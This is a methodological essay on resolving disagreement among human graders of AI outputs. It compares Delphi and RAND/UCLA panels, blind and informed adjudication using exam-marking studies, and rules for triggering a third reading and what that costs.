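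The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which medical researchers use to decide when a treatment is worth giving, combines features of Delphi and the nominal group technique. Panellists first rate each case at home on a scale from 1 to 9. They then meet to discuss the cases, and each gets a sheet showing their own ratings and the anonymous distribution of everyone's. The moderator tells them at the start that they don't have to agree. The moderator knows who gave each outlying rating, but asks for that person's thoughts without identifying them as the outlier. After the discussion, the panellists rate the cases again.

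Panellists who disagree may discover that they were imagining different patients, and they can then split the case in two. For example, the physicians could rate the fever answer once for a baby under three months and once for an older child.

### One answer through two Delphi rounds

Suppose the nine physicians grade the fever answer from 1 (dangerous) to 9 (excellent):

| Physician | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | Median | Middle half |
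|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 to 7 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 to 4 |

After the first round, the facilitator reports a median of 6 and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the grades) of 4 points. The physicians who gave low grades wrote that the answer leaves out when to see a doctor, and that a feverish baby under three months needs urgent attention. Those who gave high grades wrote that all the advice was correct and that parents know to call a doctor if a child gets worse.

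Physicians D to G hadn't thought of a young baby, so they lower their grades. Physician H lowers hers by one point, and Physician I keeps his 8. If the evaluator had decided to stop once the interquartile range was 2 points or less, the panel would now be finished, with a final grade of 3. *Experts’ views on the implementation of digital interventions for eating disorders* used the same cut-off to define consensus on a 10-point scale. The average first-round grade was 5.4, so the second round has changed a middling grade to a clear fail.

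### The RAND/UCLA definition of disagreement

The RAND/UCLA method divides its scale into three regions: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Under its classic definition, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate a case in the bottom region and at least three rate it in the top one. It agrees if no more than two ratings fall outside the region that contains the median. A treatment is appropriate if the median is 7 to 9 without disagreement, inappropriate if the median is 1 to 3 without disagreement, and uncertain otherwise.

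In the first round, three physicians graded the fever answer in the bottom region and four in the top, so the panel disagreed and the result was uncertain. In the second round, five grades were in the bottom region and two in the top, so there was no disagreement, and the median of 3 made the answer unacceptable. The panel didn't formally agree either, because four grades were outside the bottom region, but the classification depends only on the median and whether there is disagreement.

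One physician could have changed this result. If G had stayed at 7, the top region would have contained three grades and the answer would have remained uncertain, despite a median of 3. A newer definition depends less on the boundaries between regions and works for panels of any size. It finds disagreement when the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles exceeds a threshold:

threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the gap's midpoint from 5)

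In the first round, these percentiles were 3.8 and 7, with a midpoint of 5.4. The gap of 3.2 exceeded the threshold of 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 2.95, so the panel disagreed. In the second round, the gap was 1 and the threshold was 4.6, so the panel no longer disagreed. If G had stayed at 7, the gap would have been 2.8 and the threshold 3.25, so there would still have been no disagreement under the newer definition.

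### Consensus and stability

Consensus means graders give similar grades in the same round, while stability means their grades stop changing between rounds. The fever panel reached consensus under the interquartile rule, but its grades weren't stable, because five of the nine physicians changed their grades and the median fell by three points. A rule based on stability would require a third round.

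Whether the panel reached consensus depends on how consensus is defined. *Core Self‐Reported Variables for Next‐Generation Colorectal Cancer Risk Prediction* notes that Delphi studies have no universally accepted definition, and required 15 of its 17 experts (88%) to rate an item within three consecutive points. Only seven of the nine physicians (78%) were that close in the second round, so their panel would have missed this threshold. An evaluator should choose the definition before seeing the grades, because she could get either result by choosing it afterward.

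A panel's grades can also be stable without consensus. If all nine physicians had repeated their first-round grades after reading one another's reasons, another round would probably have achieved little. In such a case, the evaluator should report the disagreement. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, treat stability as the accepted reason to stop, and warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have fundamental reasons for disagreeing.

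Some studies use both consensus and stability as criteria. *Delphi method validation of a tool for planning home visits* describes a plan to consider dropping categories that had not reached consensus after four rounds and whose ratings had not changed significantly. To judge stability, an evaluator should look at individual grades as well as the median. If physician B had moved from 3 to 7 and physician F from 7 to 3, the median and spread would have stayed the same even though both had reversed their opinions.

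If graders still disagree about an answer at the end, the evaluator doesn't need to force a grade. She can put the answer in a separate ambiguous set, as *AcuityBench* does with its disputed cases, or fail it if the evaluation is a safety check. If she uses the RAND/UCLA label "uncertain", she should also report the grades, because the label applies both when nine physicians all give a 5 and when a panel is divided between 2s and 8s.

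### What the experiments found

RAND, an American research organisation, developed Delphi around 1950. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the method's aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that the range of answers usually narrowed from round to round in a series of RAND experiments. But answers can converge without becoming significantly more accurate, as they did in Lorenz and colleagues' student groups.

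Rowe and Wright counted the studies that had compared accuracy or the quality of judgements:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | No clear difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of independent or first-round estimates | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary group meeting | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The nominal group technique | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The 12 favourable studies in the first row are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Only five reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. In the other seven, Delphi was either better more often than not, better by an amount that wasn't significant, or better only under certain conditions. In one of the unfavourable studies, the Delphi panels did worse than their first-round averages on seven of eight questions.

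Most of the panellists were students, often answering factual questions such as the diameter of Jupiter, and many of the experiments left out the written reasons, so the studies may underestimate Delphi. In one study, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on others, which is a reason to choose a panel whose expertise covers the disputed point.

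The comparison between Delphi and nominal groups favours neither method. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), also found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. Rowe and Wright prefer Delphi because it costs less and nobody has to travel. An evaluator whose physicians work in the same hospital might reasonably choose a nominal group.

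Like open discussion, Delphi rounds and the nominal group technique probably improve on averaging less for grades on a short scale than for forecasts, unless one grader knows something the others don't.

### Reasons, anonymity and movement towards the median

If every physician moves halfway towards the median, the panel's grade doesn't improve. The first-round grades of 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 would become 4, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 6.5, 7 and 7. The interquartile range would fall from 4 to 2, which meets the evaluator's stopping rule, and the RAND/UCLA disagreement would disappear, but the median would still be 6. The panel's grade becomes more accurate only if physicians who are wrong move further than those who are right, and physicians can't easily tell from the median alone which they are.

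Written reasons can help graders revise their grades. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright asked people to revise their forecasts after seeing other people's reasons, only averages, or nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate, and their accuracy improved most. Other experiments found that feedback without reasons was no better than asking people to think again, and sometimes worse. An evaluator who can give only one kind of feedback should therefore give reasons.

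Convergence among graders can be mistaken for improvement. For example, in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three language models graded students' oral exams out of 20, saw one another's assessments and graded again. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.52 to 0.86 for one group of students.

| Model | Average grade before | Change | Average grade after |
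|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 16.3 | −1.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.7 | +0.3 | 14.0 |
| Claude | 13.0 | +0.9 | 13.9 |

Each model moved between a third and a half of the way towards the average of the other two, and the overall average stayed at 14.3. Splitting the difference would produce much the same pattern, so these averages don't show whether the grades became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the models revised their grades for substantive reasons rather than merely splitting the difference, because the most lenient model moved furthest, but that model also had the furthest to go.

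The benefit of anonymity is harder to isolate. Hiding reviewers' names at the UAI conference reduced the influence of senior researchers, but that trial did not measure accuracy. Delphi's record against ordinary meetings could be due to anonymity, private grading or equal weights. If anonymous exchange were the main advantage, Delphi should beat the nominal group technique, whose members know who is speaking, but it hasn't done so consistently. Talking may convey reasons better than writing, though, which could hide a real benefit of anonymity.

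### Delphi in AI evaluations

Few published studies use Delphi rounds to grade AI outputs. *The Consistency and Quality of ChatGPT Responses Compared to Clinical Guidelines*, an older evaluation of ChatGPT's answers about ovarian cancer, is labeled a Delphi approach in its subtitle. Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used parts of the procedure or applied it to something other than outputs.

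*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used the RAND/UCLA scale without a second round. Three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 medical actions, most of them generated by language models. The three ratings were within two points of one another for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. An automatic grader then used the ratings to score models' advice.

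Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it to a lower tier. They chose this rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy and carry the most weight in the scores. But if each physician independently recognised 80% of severe harms, all three would recognise only 51%. A second round in which the physicians shared their reasons might have shown whether the dissenting physician had missed something or had a good objection.

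In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), five experts ranked eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. They did this in three rounds, the last of which was an anonymous, moderated discussion on a web forum. Their final rankings still differed. Four of the five experts ranked the same piece as the hardest, and one piece ranged from third to sixth place. The experts judged difficulty rather than the quality of a model's work, but ranking contested items is similar to grading them.

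*PHMForge* (2026), which tests AI agents on industrial maintenance, used something like a Delphi round to check its test scenarios. Two experts' scores differed by at least two points on seven of 30 scenarios. Each expert first reread those scenarios alone, knowing the other's score, and the two then discussed any remaining disagreements with a moderator. The team revised and kept six of the scenarios and replaced the seventh.

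Researchers sometimes use "Delphi" for a process that includes a meeting instead of anonymous rounds. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), annotators working alone rated the difficulty of test questions, rather than AI outputs, and then held what the researchers call a Delphi consensus meeting. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), pairs of specialists reviewed each case separately and then met to score the model's diagnosis together.

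Delphi is more common earlier in an evaluation, when experts decide what graders should look for. In *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025), a panel of ten experts helped choose and refine the quality dimensions for AI-assisted stories. Researchers have built quality indexes for health chatbots in a similar way. Even after a panel agrees on criteria, graders can still disagree about whether a particular answer meets them.

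Researchers also compare models with Delphi panels. In *Artificial intelligence as a clinical tool*, ear, nose and throat specialists and ChatGPT-4 rated the same 38 statements about tinnitus. The specialists and ChatGPT matched on whether there was a consensus for 28 statements. On the other ten, ChatGPT more often indicated a consensus where the specialists had none. A reference set that forced a single answer for those statements would have hidden this difference.

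### Drop-out, delay and cost

Experts can drop out between rounds, and this can change a grade without anyone changing their mind. If physicians A and B had left after the first round and the others had repeated their grades, the fever answer's median would have risen from 6 to 7, with only one grade left in the bottom region. The answer would then have looked acceptable. The evaluator should report how many experts left and recalculate the result with the last grades they gave included.

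Drop-out varies between studies. The second round was completed by 21 of 24 experts in the eating-disorder study and by all 22 panellists in *Prioritizing Pediatric Eye Care in Saudi Arabia*. Rowe and Wright point out that accuracy might improve if the least able panellists left, but the busiest may leave instead. They suggest that three rounds are generally enough. In one experiment they describe, accuracy improved until the third round and then fell, and in another it improved until the fourth.

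Delphi rounds often take weeks. The Saudi team collected and analysed its first round in two weeks, but the medication study kept its second round open for five weeks, and the home-visit study allowed a month for each round. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026) calls Delphi slow and resource intensive, and tests whether an AI system could do the human reviewer's work after the first round. A developer who plans to release a model next week would have to use a nominal group or ask panellists to respond within a day.

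If each of the nine physicians spends ten minutes on an answer in the first round and five in the second, the panel needs 2.25 hours per answer, or 45 hours for the 20 contested answers, not counting the facilitator's time. A third reader would need about three hours and 20 minutes for the same 20 answers. If 22.5% of 1,000 answers were split, as in HealthBench, the Delphi panel would take about 500 hours. A smaller panel may be good enough, since one experiment that Rowe and Wright cite found no significant difference in effectiveness between groups of three, seven and 11.

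Several rounds make sense for a few answers, when a wrong grade would have serious consequences and the graders probably know different things. The fever answer might qualify if its grade decided whether the developer released the chatbot, or set the rule for grading every answer that lacks a warning. If one grader has only missed a line, showing them the line is much quicker.

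## Should the adjudicator see the earlier grades?

An adjudicator who sees the earlier grades tends to move towards them, so her grade is no longer independent. But she may also learn of a fault she would have missed. For a long AI output, a sensible compromise is for her to record a blind grade first, then read the earlier graders' reasons and record any change. Most of the evidence comes from school exams, though two AI studies from 2026 tried parts of this procedure.

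### From a fresh grade to full disclosure

In blind adjudication, the adjudicator grades without seeing the earlier grades or comments, while in informed adjudication she sees one or both. Hiding which model wrote the answer is a separate precaution that makes sense in either case.

Suppose a senior physician has to settle the fever answer, which two colleagues gave a 4 and a 2. The evaluator has to decide how much to tell her:

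| What she learns | What this can correct | Bias it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the answer arrives among undisputed ones | Slips that she doesn't repeat | None from the earlier graders, though she may miss what they missed |
| That the graders disagreed | Careless reading on her part | She may hunt for a fault until she finds one, or play safe with a middling grade |
| The grades | A wild grade of her own, which she may recheck | Anchoring on one grade, or splitting the difference |
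| The reasons | A fault she overlooked, or a misreading of the rubric | Attention only to what the reasons mention, or belief in a persuasive mistake |
| The graders' names | Too little weight on a specialist's point | Deference to a senior colleague |

Showing the adjudicator the grades without the reasons is probably the worst choice. If she sees only a 4 and a 2, she can't tell that the graders disagree about a missing warning, for example, and she may be drawn to a 3 as a compromise. She could instead see the reasons without the grades, although she will still be able to guess the rough grade from a comment such as "unsafe".

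### How far examiners move towards marks they can see

Exam researchers have tested how seeing the original marks affects re-marking. In Murphy's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), two senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. According to *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, the examiners' marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 when they could see the original marks and 5.51 when they couldn't.

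*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007) used 200 scripts in each of two subjects. In each subject, two senior examiners re-marked half the scripts blind and the other half with the first examiner's marks and comments visible. They then swapped halves, so every script was re-marked both ways.

| Senior examiners' re-marks compared with the originals | Classical Greek, blind | Classical Greek, informed | English, blind | English, informed |
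|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, in marks | 1.97 | 0.67 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| Exactly the same mark | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Difference above 10% of the available marks | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

The English paper is the better guide to grading chatbot advice, because its examiners had to judge the quality of a piece of writing, while the Greek examiners mostly looked for specified responses. Seeing the earlier marks didn't save time in either subject, as examiners marked five or six scripts an hour with or without them.

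The English examiners also had different standards, which the informed marks largely concealed. The original marks averaged 22.1 out of 40. On the same scripts, the senior examiners averaged 25.3 when they marked blind but only 22.7 when they could see the original marks, a gap about four-fifths smaller.

Ofqual describes a similar problem in studies by Billington and by Meadows and Baird. Senior examiners who checked junior examiners' marking with the original marks visible appeared to overestimate its accuracy.

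### Why an informed grade is not a third vote

Suppose the senior physician would have given the fever answer a 5 if she had graded it blind. The mean of the three grades would have been 3.67. If she instead sees the 4 and the 2 and settles on a 3, the mean stays at 3. The evaluators can then report three graders, even though the final grade reflects only two people's opinions.

A simple model shows how much is lost. Suppose her grade is a mixture:

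informed grade = w × (mean of the earlier grades) + (1 − w) × (her own view)

If the evaluator averages all three grades, the adjudicator's own view has a weight of (1 − w)/3. This is a third if she ignores the earlier grades (w = 0), but only 7% if w is 0.8, roughly the value implied by the English examiners' averages. If the graders' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, adding a blind third grade lowers the typical error of the mean from 0.71 points to 0.58, while adding an informed one with w at 0.8 lowers it to 0.66.

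Fearnley looked for this effect in real double marking in *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, a report for QCA, the English exams body of the time. Some second markers saw the first marker's annotations and others got clean scripts. Double marking made a significant difference to reliability for only one examiner across the two subjects when the scripts were annotated. It helped more examiners when the scripts were clean, although those gains were also small.

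An informed grade can still be the final grade. It should then replace the earlier grades instead of being combined with them in an average or a vote, and the evaluation should report it as one person's decision.

### Accuracy in the exam studies

An adjudicator who moves towards an earlier grade does no harm if that grade is right. Ofqual tested accuracy by having 32 senior examiners reconsider 280 scripts from three exams. In one procedure, they reviewed the original marking and were told to change a mark only if they couldn't justify it. In another, they marked clean copies. In a third, two examiners marked a clean copy independently, then settled their differences by discussion. Ofqual estimated each script's true score as the average of all its blind marks.

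Two blind marks followed by discussion worked best, with 86% of final marks within two marks of the estimated true score, compared with 74% of the original marks. The informed review came second, about five or six percentage points behind. A single blind re-mark did worse than the review, even though the estimated true score was an average that included each blind mark, which slightly favoured the re-mark.

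This is weaker evidence for disclosure than it looks, because the single blind re-mark replaced the original mark and so discarded the first marker's opinion. A reviewer who adjusts the original mark keeps some of both opinions. Averaging the original mark with one blind re-mark would also have kept both, but none of Ofqual's procedures did this.

Vidal Rodeiro's figures allow a rough check, because assistant examiners also re-marked every script blind, and their marks can serve as an imperfect outside standard. In English, the senior examiners' blind marks correlated with the assistants' marks at 0.68, and their informed marks at 0.74. The published correlations and standard deviations imply that the average of the original mark and the senior examiner's blind mark would have correlated at 0.75. In Greek, the three figures are 0.948, 0.955 and 0.961. The differences are small, and correlations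 don't measure overall leniency, but these figures give no sign that seeing the earlier marks helped more than averaging two independent marks would have.

The instructions and the stakes may matter too. In one of Ofqual's exams, reviewers lowered 23% of marks in the original appeals, when candidates' results depended on them, and 38% in the experiment. Ofqual suggests that examiners may be reluctant to take marks away from a real candidate, though the examiners may simply have been more severe in the experiment. An adjudicator who knows that a product launch depends on her grade might feel a similar pressure.

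### Comments that point to an error

The case for disclosure is stronger when a fault is hard to find. A blind adjudicator could easily miss a wrong dose in a long treatment plan, but one who reads "check the dose on page 12" can look it up. But the same comment may distract her from a fault on page 20. Vidal Rodeiro, citing a 1984 study by Wilmut, raises the concern that a second examiner is more likely to miss something important if the first examiner missed it.

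Cecil and Freedman used comments in this way in *Beyond Majority Vote*. They recruited 21 general practitioners to adjudicate 834 passages from chatbot answers. Earlier annotators or a language-model judge had disagreed about most of these passages. The doctors knew that some reviewers had reported errors and others hadn't. They first judged each passage from their own knowledge, then read the comments that annotators and the model had written about possible errors. Doctors who hadn't reported an error then judged the passage again.

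| First judgement | Share of all judgements | Major error after comments | Minor error after comments | No error after comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | 35% | Not asked again | Not asked again | Not asked again |
| Minor error | 30% | Not asked again | Not asked again | Not asked again |
| Needs research | 12% | 8% | 4% | Under 0.5% |
| No error | 22% | 2% | 6% | 15% |

The comments raised the share of judgements that reported an error from 65% to 85%. Just over a third of the "no error" judgements changed, mostly to a minor error. Nearly all the "needs research" judgements changed to an error, and about two-thirds of those errors were major.

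These changes don't show that the comments were right. The follow-up question began "Assuming the comments are correct", so the doctors were judging how bad the error would be if the comment were true, rather than whether it was true. Annotators were required to comment only when they found a problem, so the doctors read criticism of a passage but rarely a defence of it. Some comments were about missing information or unclear writing, which a doctor might not otherwise have counted as errors.

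The recorded changes could also go only from no error to error, because doctors who had already reported an error didn't get the follow-up question. Doctors could go back and edit their first answers, but the data include only the final version. The table therefore doesn't show whether any doctor withdrew an error after reading the comments, or added one by editing the first answer.

A separate group of 156 fact-checkers judged the same passages, but had to look for evidence. They initially chose "needs research" in 35% of their judgements, and in almost a quarter of those they found evidence that the passage was correct. Only two of the passages that the doctors marked "needs research" ended up with no error. The groups differ in expertise and didn't set aside the same passages, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that adjudicators should have to check a comment before they act on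 it.

Whether comments help the adjudicator depends on how often they are right. Suppose 100 answers each have a comment alleging a serious fault, and 60 of the comments are correct. If the adjudicator finds 30% of real faults without seeing the comments, she misses 42. If she reads the comments and accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, she misses 3 faults and wrongly marks 8 answers as faulty, for a total of 11 mistakes. If only 10 of the comments are correct, she makes about 7 mistakes without the comments and 18 or 19 with them.

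### Hiding which items are disputed

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, kept their annotator blind. They were comparing two language-model judges, a cheap one called JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and wanted to know whether the judge or the benchmark label was wrong when a judge contradicted a label. From 990 items, they took all 163 on which at least one judge contradicted the label, and mixed in 20 on which both judges matched it. A member of the research team then judged all 183 without being shown the labels, the judges' verdicts or which items were disputed. The researchers also randomised the order of the answers when an item had two to compare.

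The 20 undisputed items are controls. If a packet contains only disputed items, the adjudicator knows that someone has objected to every one, and she may reread a sound answer until she finds something wrong with it. When the packet also includes undisputed items, she can't be sure that any given item was disputed. The controls also show how often she rejects a grade that nobody else has questioned.

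The annotator agreed with the label on 18 of the 20 controls and reached no definite verdict on the other two. That is reassuring, but an annotator who wrongly reversed 14% of undisputed labels would still have about a 5% chance of reversing none out of 20.

Twenty controls also do little to hide the disputed items, which made up 89% of the packet. The annotator knew the study's purpose and could have been right 89% of the time by guessing "disputed" for every item. Using as many controls as disputed items would hide them much better, but would have meant judging another 143 items. The controls should also be about as hard as the disputed items, or the adjudicator will recognise them because they are easy.

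Hiding the labels from the human annotator may have mattered most where the labels were wrong. On 26 items that asked whether the evidence supported an answer, both judges had disagreed with the label, and the final human verdict agreed with the judges on 24. An annotator who could see the official label might have deferred to it, but the study had no such annotator for comparison.

Li and colleagues had planned a second human pass but used a language model instead. An author settled the 39 items on which the model and the annotator differed. This author had seen the overall results, but not the labels or verdicts for individual items, so this last step was less blinded than the first.

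### Grading blind, then revising

An evaluator can combine the controls with a two-step judgement. Suppose the senior physician receives the fever answer among several undisputed ones and gives it a 4. The software locks that grade. She then reads comments from two colleagues. One wrote that all the advice is correct, and the other wrote that the answer leaves out when to see a doctor. She rereads the answer, finds that the warning is missing, and lowers her grade to 2.

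The evaluator now has three independent grades of 4, 2 and 4, and an informed grade of 2. She can use the independent grades to measure agreement or calculate a mean, and the informed grade to decide whether the answer is safe to show to a parent. She can also see from the record what changed the physician's mind. The evaluator should decide in advance which grade will be final.

The revision step should be designed more carefully than Cecil and Freedman's. Every adjudicator should be able to revise, including those who have already reported a fault, and should see reasons from both sides. These reasons are better shown without grades or names, because grant reviewers in Teplitskiy's experiment often changed their scores after seeing invented scores. Any adjudicator who revises should also have to point to something in the answer or the rubric that justifies the change.

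Recording a grade first could make the adjudicator reluctant to abandon it. Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers rarely withdrew an error they had flagged after looking for evidence, but that may be because they were right the first time, or because they went back and edited their first answers. An evaluator worried about this could give the second step to someone else, but that would take another expert's time.

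The second step isn't always worth doing. If the evaluator only wants a third grade for an average, she can stop after the blind one. Rereading is more useful when the output is long and the alleged fault is serious, provided that adjudicators check the comments. She can test whether they do by including a few comments she knows are wrong, after warning the adjudicators that some will be. If they accept most of those, she should use the blind grades instead.

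## How large must a difference be to trigger adjudication, and what does it cost?

The right trigger depends on how the evaluator will use the grades. An evaluator who needs just a pass or a fail can call a third reader only when the first two grades fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. Adjudicating every difference costs much more, and in a large study of school essays it changed very few results.

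### Four triggers

Suppose physicians grade chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and the pass mark is 3.5, so a 4 or a 5 is a pass. The evaluator could adjudicate an answer whenever its two grades differ, only when they differ by more than one point, only when they fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, or whenever their mean is within half a point of the pass mark.

| Two grades | Any difference | More than one point | Opposite sides of 3.5 | Mean from 3 to 4 |
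|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 and 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 and 4 | No | No | No | Yes |

All four triggers select the fever answer, which was graded 2 and 4, but they differ on narrower splits. A threshold of more than one point makes sense when graders who differ by one point mostly do so because the answer falls between two descriptions in the rubric, since a third reader would have the same trouble choosing. But under this threshold, an answer graded 3 and 4 doesn't get a third reading, even though one grade is a fail and the other a pass, while an answer graded 1 and 3 does, even though both grades are fails.

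Only the last trigger can select answers the graders agree on, so no other trigger can lead to a review of a mistake they share.

### Rules in large testing programmes

ETS described a rule for scoring essays on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Two readers scored each essay on a six-point scale. If their scores differed by more than one point, a third reader adjudicated. Otherwise, the programme averaged the two scores.

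Texas uses different thresholds for short answers and essays. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the rules for the roughly 28% of pupils' responses that went to human readers instead of getting their final score from software. For short answers worth one or two points, a second person reads 25% of the responses, and an expert settles any difference. Two people read every essay, but an expert settles only scores that differ by more than one point on the same dimension. The conventions dimension runs from 0 to 2, so an expert settles that score only when one reader gives a 0 and the other gives a 2.

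In Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the Enem, two readers each award an essay up to 200 points on each of five criteria. According to Inep's *Redação no Enem 2018* (2018), the official guide for candidates, a third reader scores the essay if the totals differ by more than 100 points or the scores on any criterion differ by more than 80. If the third score doesn't resolve the discrepancy, the essay goes to a panel.

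The criterion threshold catches disagreements that the total would hide. Scores go up in steps of 40, as Inep's *A Redação do Enem* (2025) shows for the first criterion, so a gap of more than 80 must be at least 120. A gap that large also puts the totals more than 100 points apart, unless the readers differ in the opposite direction on other criteria. For example, if one reader gives 120 points more for grammar and 120 less for argument, the two differences cancel out in the total.

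Before 2013, the threshold for the total was 200 points. The news site Rede Notícia gave the example of scores of 640 and 480, which the exam averaged under the old rule but sends to a third reader under the new one because they differ by 160 points. The change added a lot of grading work. The education ministry estimated that 52% of the 2013 essays went to a third reader, according to Rádio Cultura Foz's *Candidatos do Enem poderão ter acesso ao espelho das redações no* (2014). Rede Notícia reports that the ministry increased the number of graders to 9,500 after simulations showed that it would need more.

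On California's bar exam, a second reading depends on how close a candidate is to passing, not on how much graders differ. According to the State Bar of California's *California Bar Exam Grading*, candidates who score at least 1390 out of 2000 after one reading pass, and those who score below 1350 fail. For everyone in between, different graders read all the written answers again, and candidates pass if the average of their two totals is at least 1390.

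This 40-point band is narrow. Under the formula in the State Bar of California's *Information for Unsuccessful Applicants* (2025), one raw point on the written section added about two points to the total in July 2025. Someone with 1370 after the first reading therefore needed a second reading about 20 raw points higher, out of a possible 700. Graders score in five-point steps, so one extra step on each of four essays would have been enough.

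The band also lies entirely below the pass mark, so a second reading can help a candidate whom the first graders marked too harshly, but nobody checks a candidate who got 1395 from lenient graders. An older rule described in the California Bar Journal required a second reading for totals from 1390 to just under 1466, when the pass mark was 1440, so it could correct mistakes in either direction. People designing an AI safety evaluation might want the reverse of the current rule, with a second reading for answers just above the pass mark, to catch dangerous ones that the first graders passed.

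### The Pennsylvania essay study

Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, tested how much adjudication improves results, using data from Pennsylvania's state writing assessment. More than 1,500 students each wrote four essays. Two teams of three scorers read every essay and scored it from 1 to 4 on each of five domains.

This design let Hill test any trigger without further scoring. He could treat two members of a team as the first readers and use the third member's score only where a rule called for it, then apply the same rule to the other team to check whether both reached the same result. He provisionally set the pass mark at an average of 2.5 per domain, or 25 points out of 40 from two scorers.

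Hill first compared no adjudication with adjudicating an essay whenever two scorers differed on any domain:

| | No adjudication | Any difference on any domain |
|---|---|---|
| Essays needing a third scorer | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' totals | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference between the teams' totals | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Totals within two points of each other | 56% | 68% |
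| Passed by one team and failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The increase from 56% to 68% is mostly an artefact. Adjudication nearly always left two matching scores on a domain, which add up to an even number, and two even totals are more likely to be within two points of each other. When Hill rounded up the odd totals in the unadjudicated set, 64% were within two points, so the extra scoring produced a gain of only four percentage points.

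He then tried narrower triggers on single essays. Without adjudication, the teams reached opposite results on 18% of essays if both scorers had to pass an essay, and on 14% if one pass was enough. When the third scorer rescored the 18% of essays that one scorer had passed and the other had failed, conflicts fell to 13%. Rescoring the 19% of essays with totals from 21 to 24, just below the pass mark, and keeping the two best scores reduced conflicts to 12%.

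The state planned to judge students on three essays, so Hill also combined three of each student's four essays and used a pass mark of 75:

| Trigger | Essays rescored | Students passed by one team and failed by the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% |
| One scorer passes an essay and the other fails it | 18% | 9% |
| Essay total of 21 to 24 | 15% | 8% |
| Either scorer gives an essay 11 or 12, just below a pass | 28% | 9% |
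| Three-essay total of 71 to 74 | 7% | 8% |

Rescoring the 7% of essays from students just below the pass mark worked as well as rescoring 15% to 28%, but rescoring none worked almost as well. The teams disagreed about 146 of 1,719 students under the most consistent rule and 150 under the least consistent one. Using three essays instead of one helped much more than rescoring, but took three times as many first readings.

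Hill measured whether the teams agreed, but not whether their scores were accurate. The last rule in the table also kept the two highest scores on each essay, which made it more lenient. The share of students whom both teams failed fell from 21% without adjudication to 18%, so some results changed because passing became easier, not because the scores became more accurate.

### Why so much rescoring changed so little

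Many of the differences that triggered a third reading were probably small. Suppose an essay lies halfway between a 2 and a 3 on organisation, and one scorer gives it a 2 and the other a 3. Their average of 2.5 is right. A third scorer can only give a whole number, so if the final result uses the two matching scores, it will be 2 or 3, which is half a point off. Adjudication may therefore correct a careless score on one domain while making an accurate average worse on another.

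Most rescoring also can't change whether a student passes. Suppose the error in each team's total follows a bell curve and is independent of the other team's. A student whose true total is exactly at the pass mark has a 50% chance of passing with either team, so the teams reach opposite results half the time. If p is the chance of passing with one team, the chance of a conflict is 2p(1 − p), which falls quickly as the student's true total moves away from the pass mark:

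| Distance from the pass mark, in standard deviations of the error | Chance that the teams conflict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

A third reading is therefore most likely to change the result for a student close to the pass mark. But it can't remove the conflicts over such students, because a slightly more precise score can still fall on either side of the mark for a student who is right on it. An evaluator who grades a chatbot against a fixed pass mark has the same problem, and grading more answers may help her more than reading the existing ones a third time.

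The size of the effect may not carry over to AI outputs. A third reader can find a dangerous dose that one physician missed, and that error can change a grade by much more than one point. The Pennsylvania result is a better guide to overall quality scores than to safety checks.

### The cost formula

If two people grade every item, the cost per item, measured in ordinary readings, is:

cost = 2 + f × c

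Here f is the share of items that the trigger selects, and c is the cost of adjudicating one item, measured in ordinary readings. With an ordinary third reader, c is 1. It is also 1 if the first two graders each spend half a reading's time discussing the item. With a senior physician who charges twice the hourly rate and takes twice as long, c is 4.

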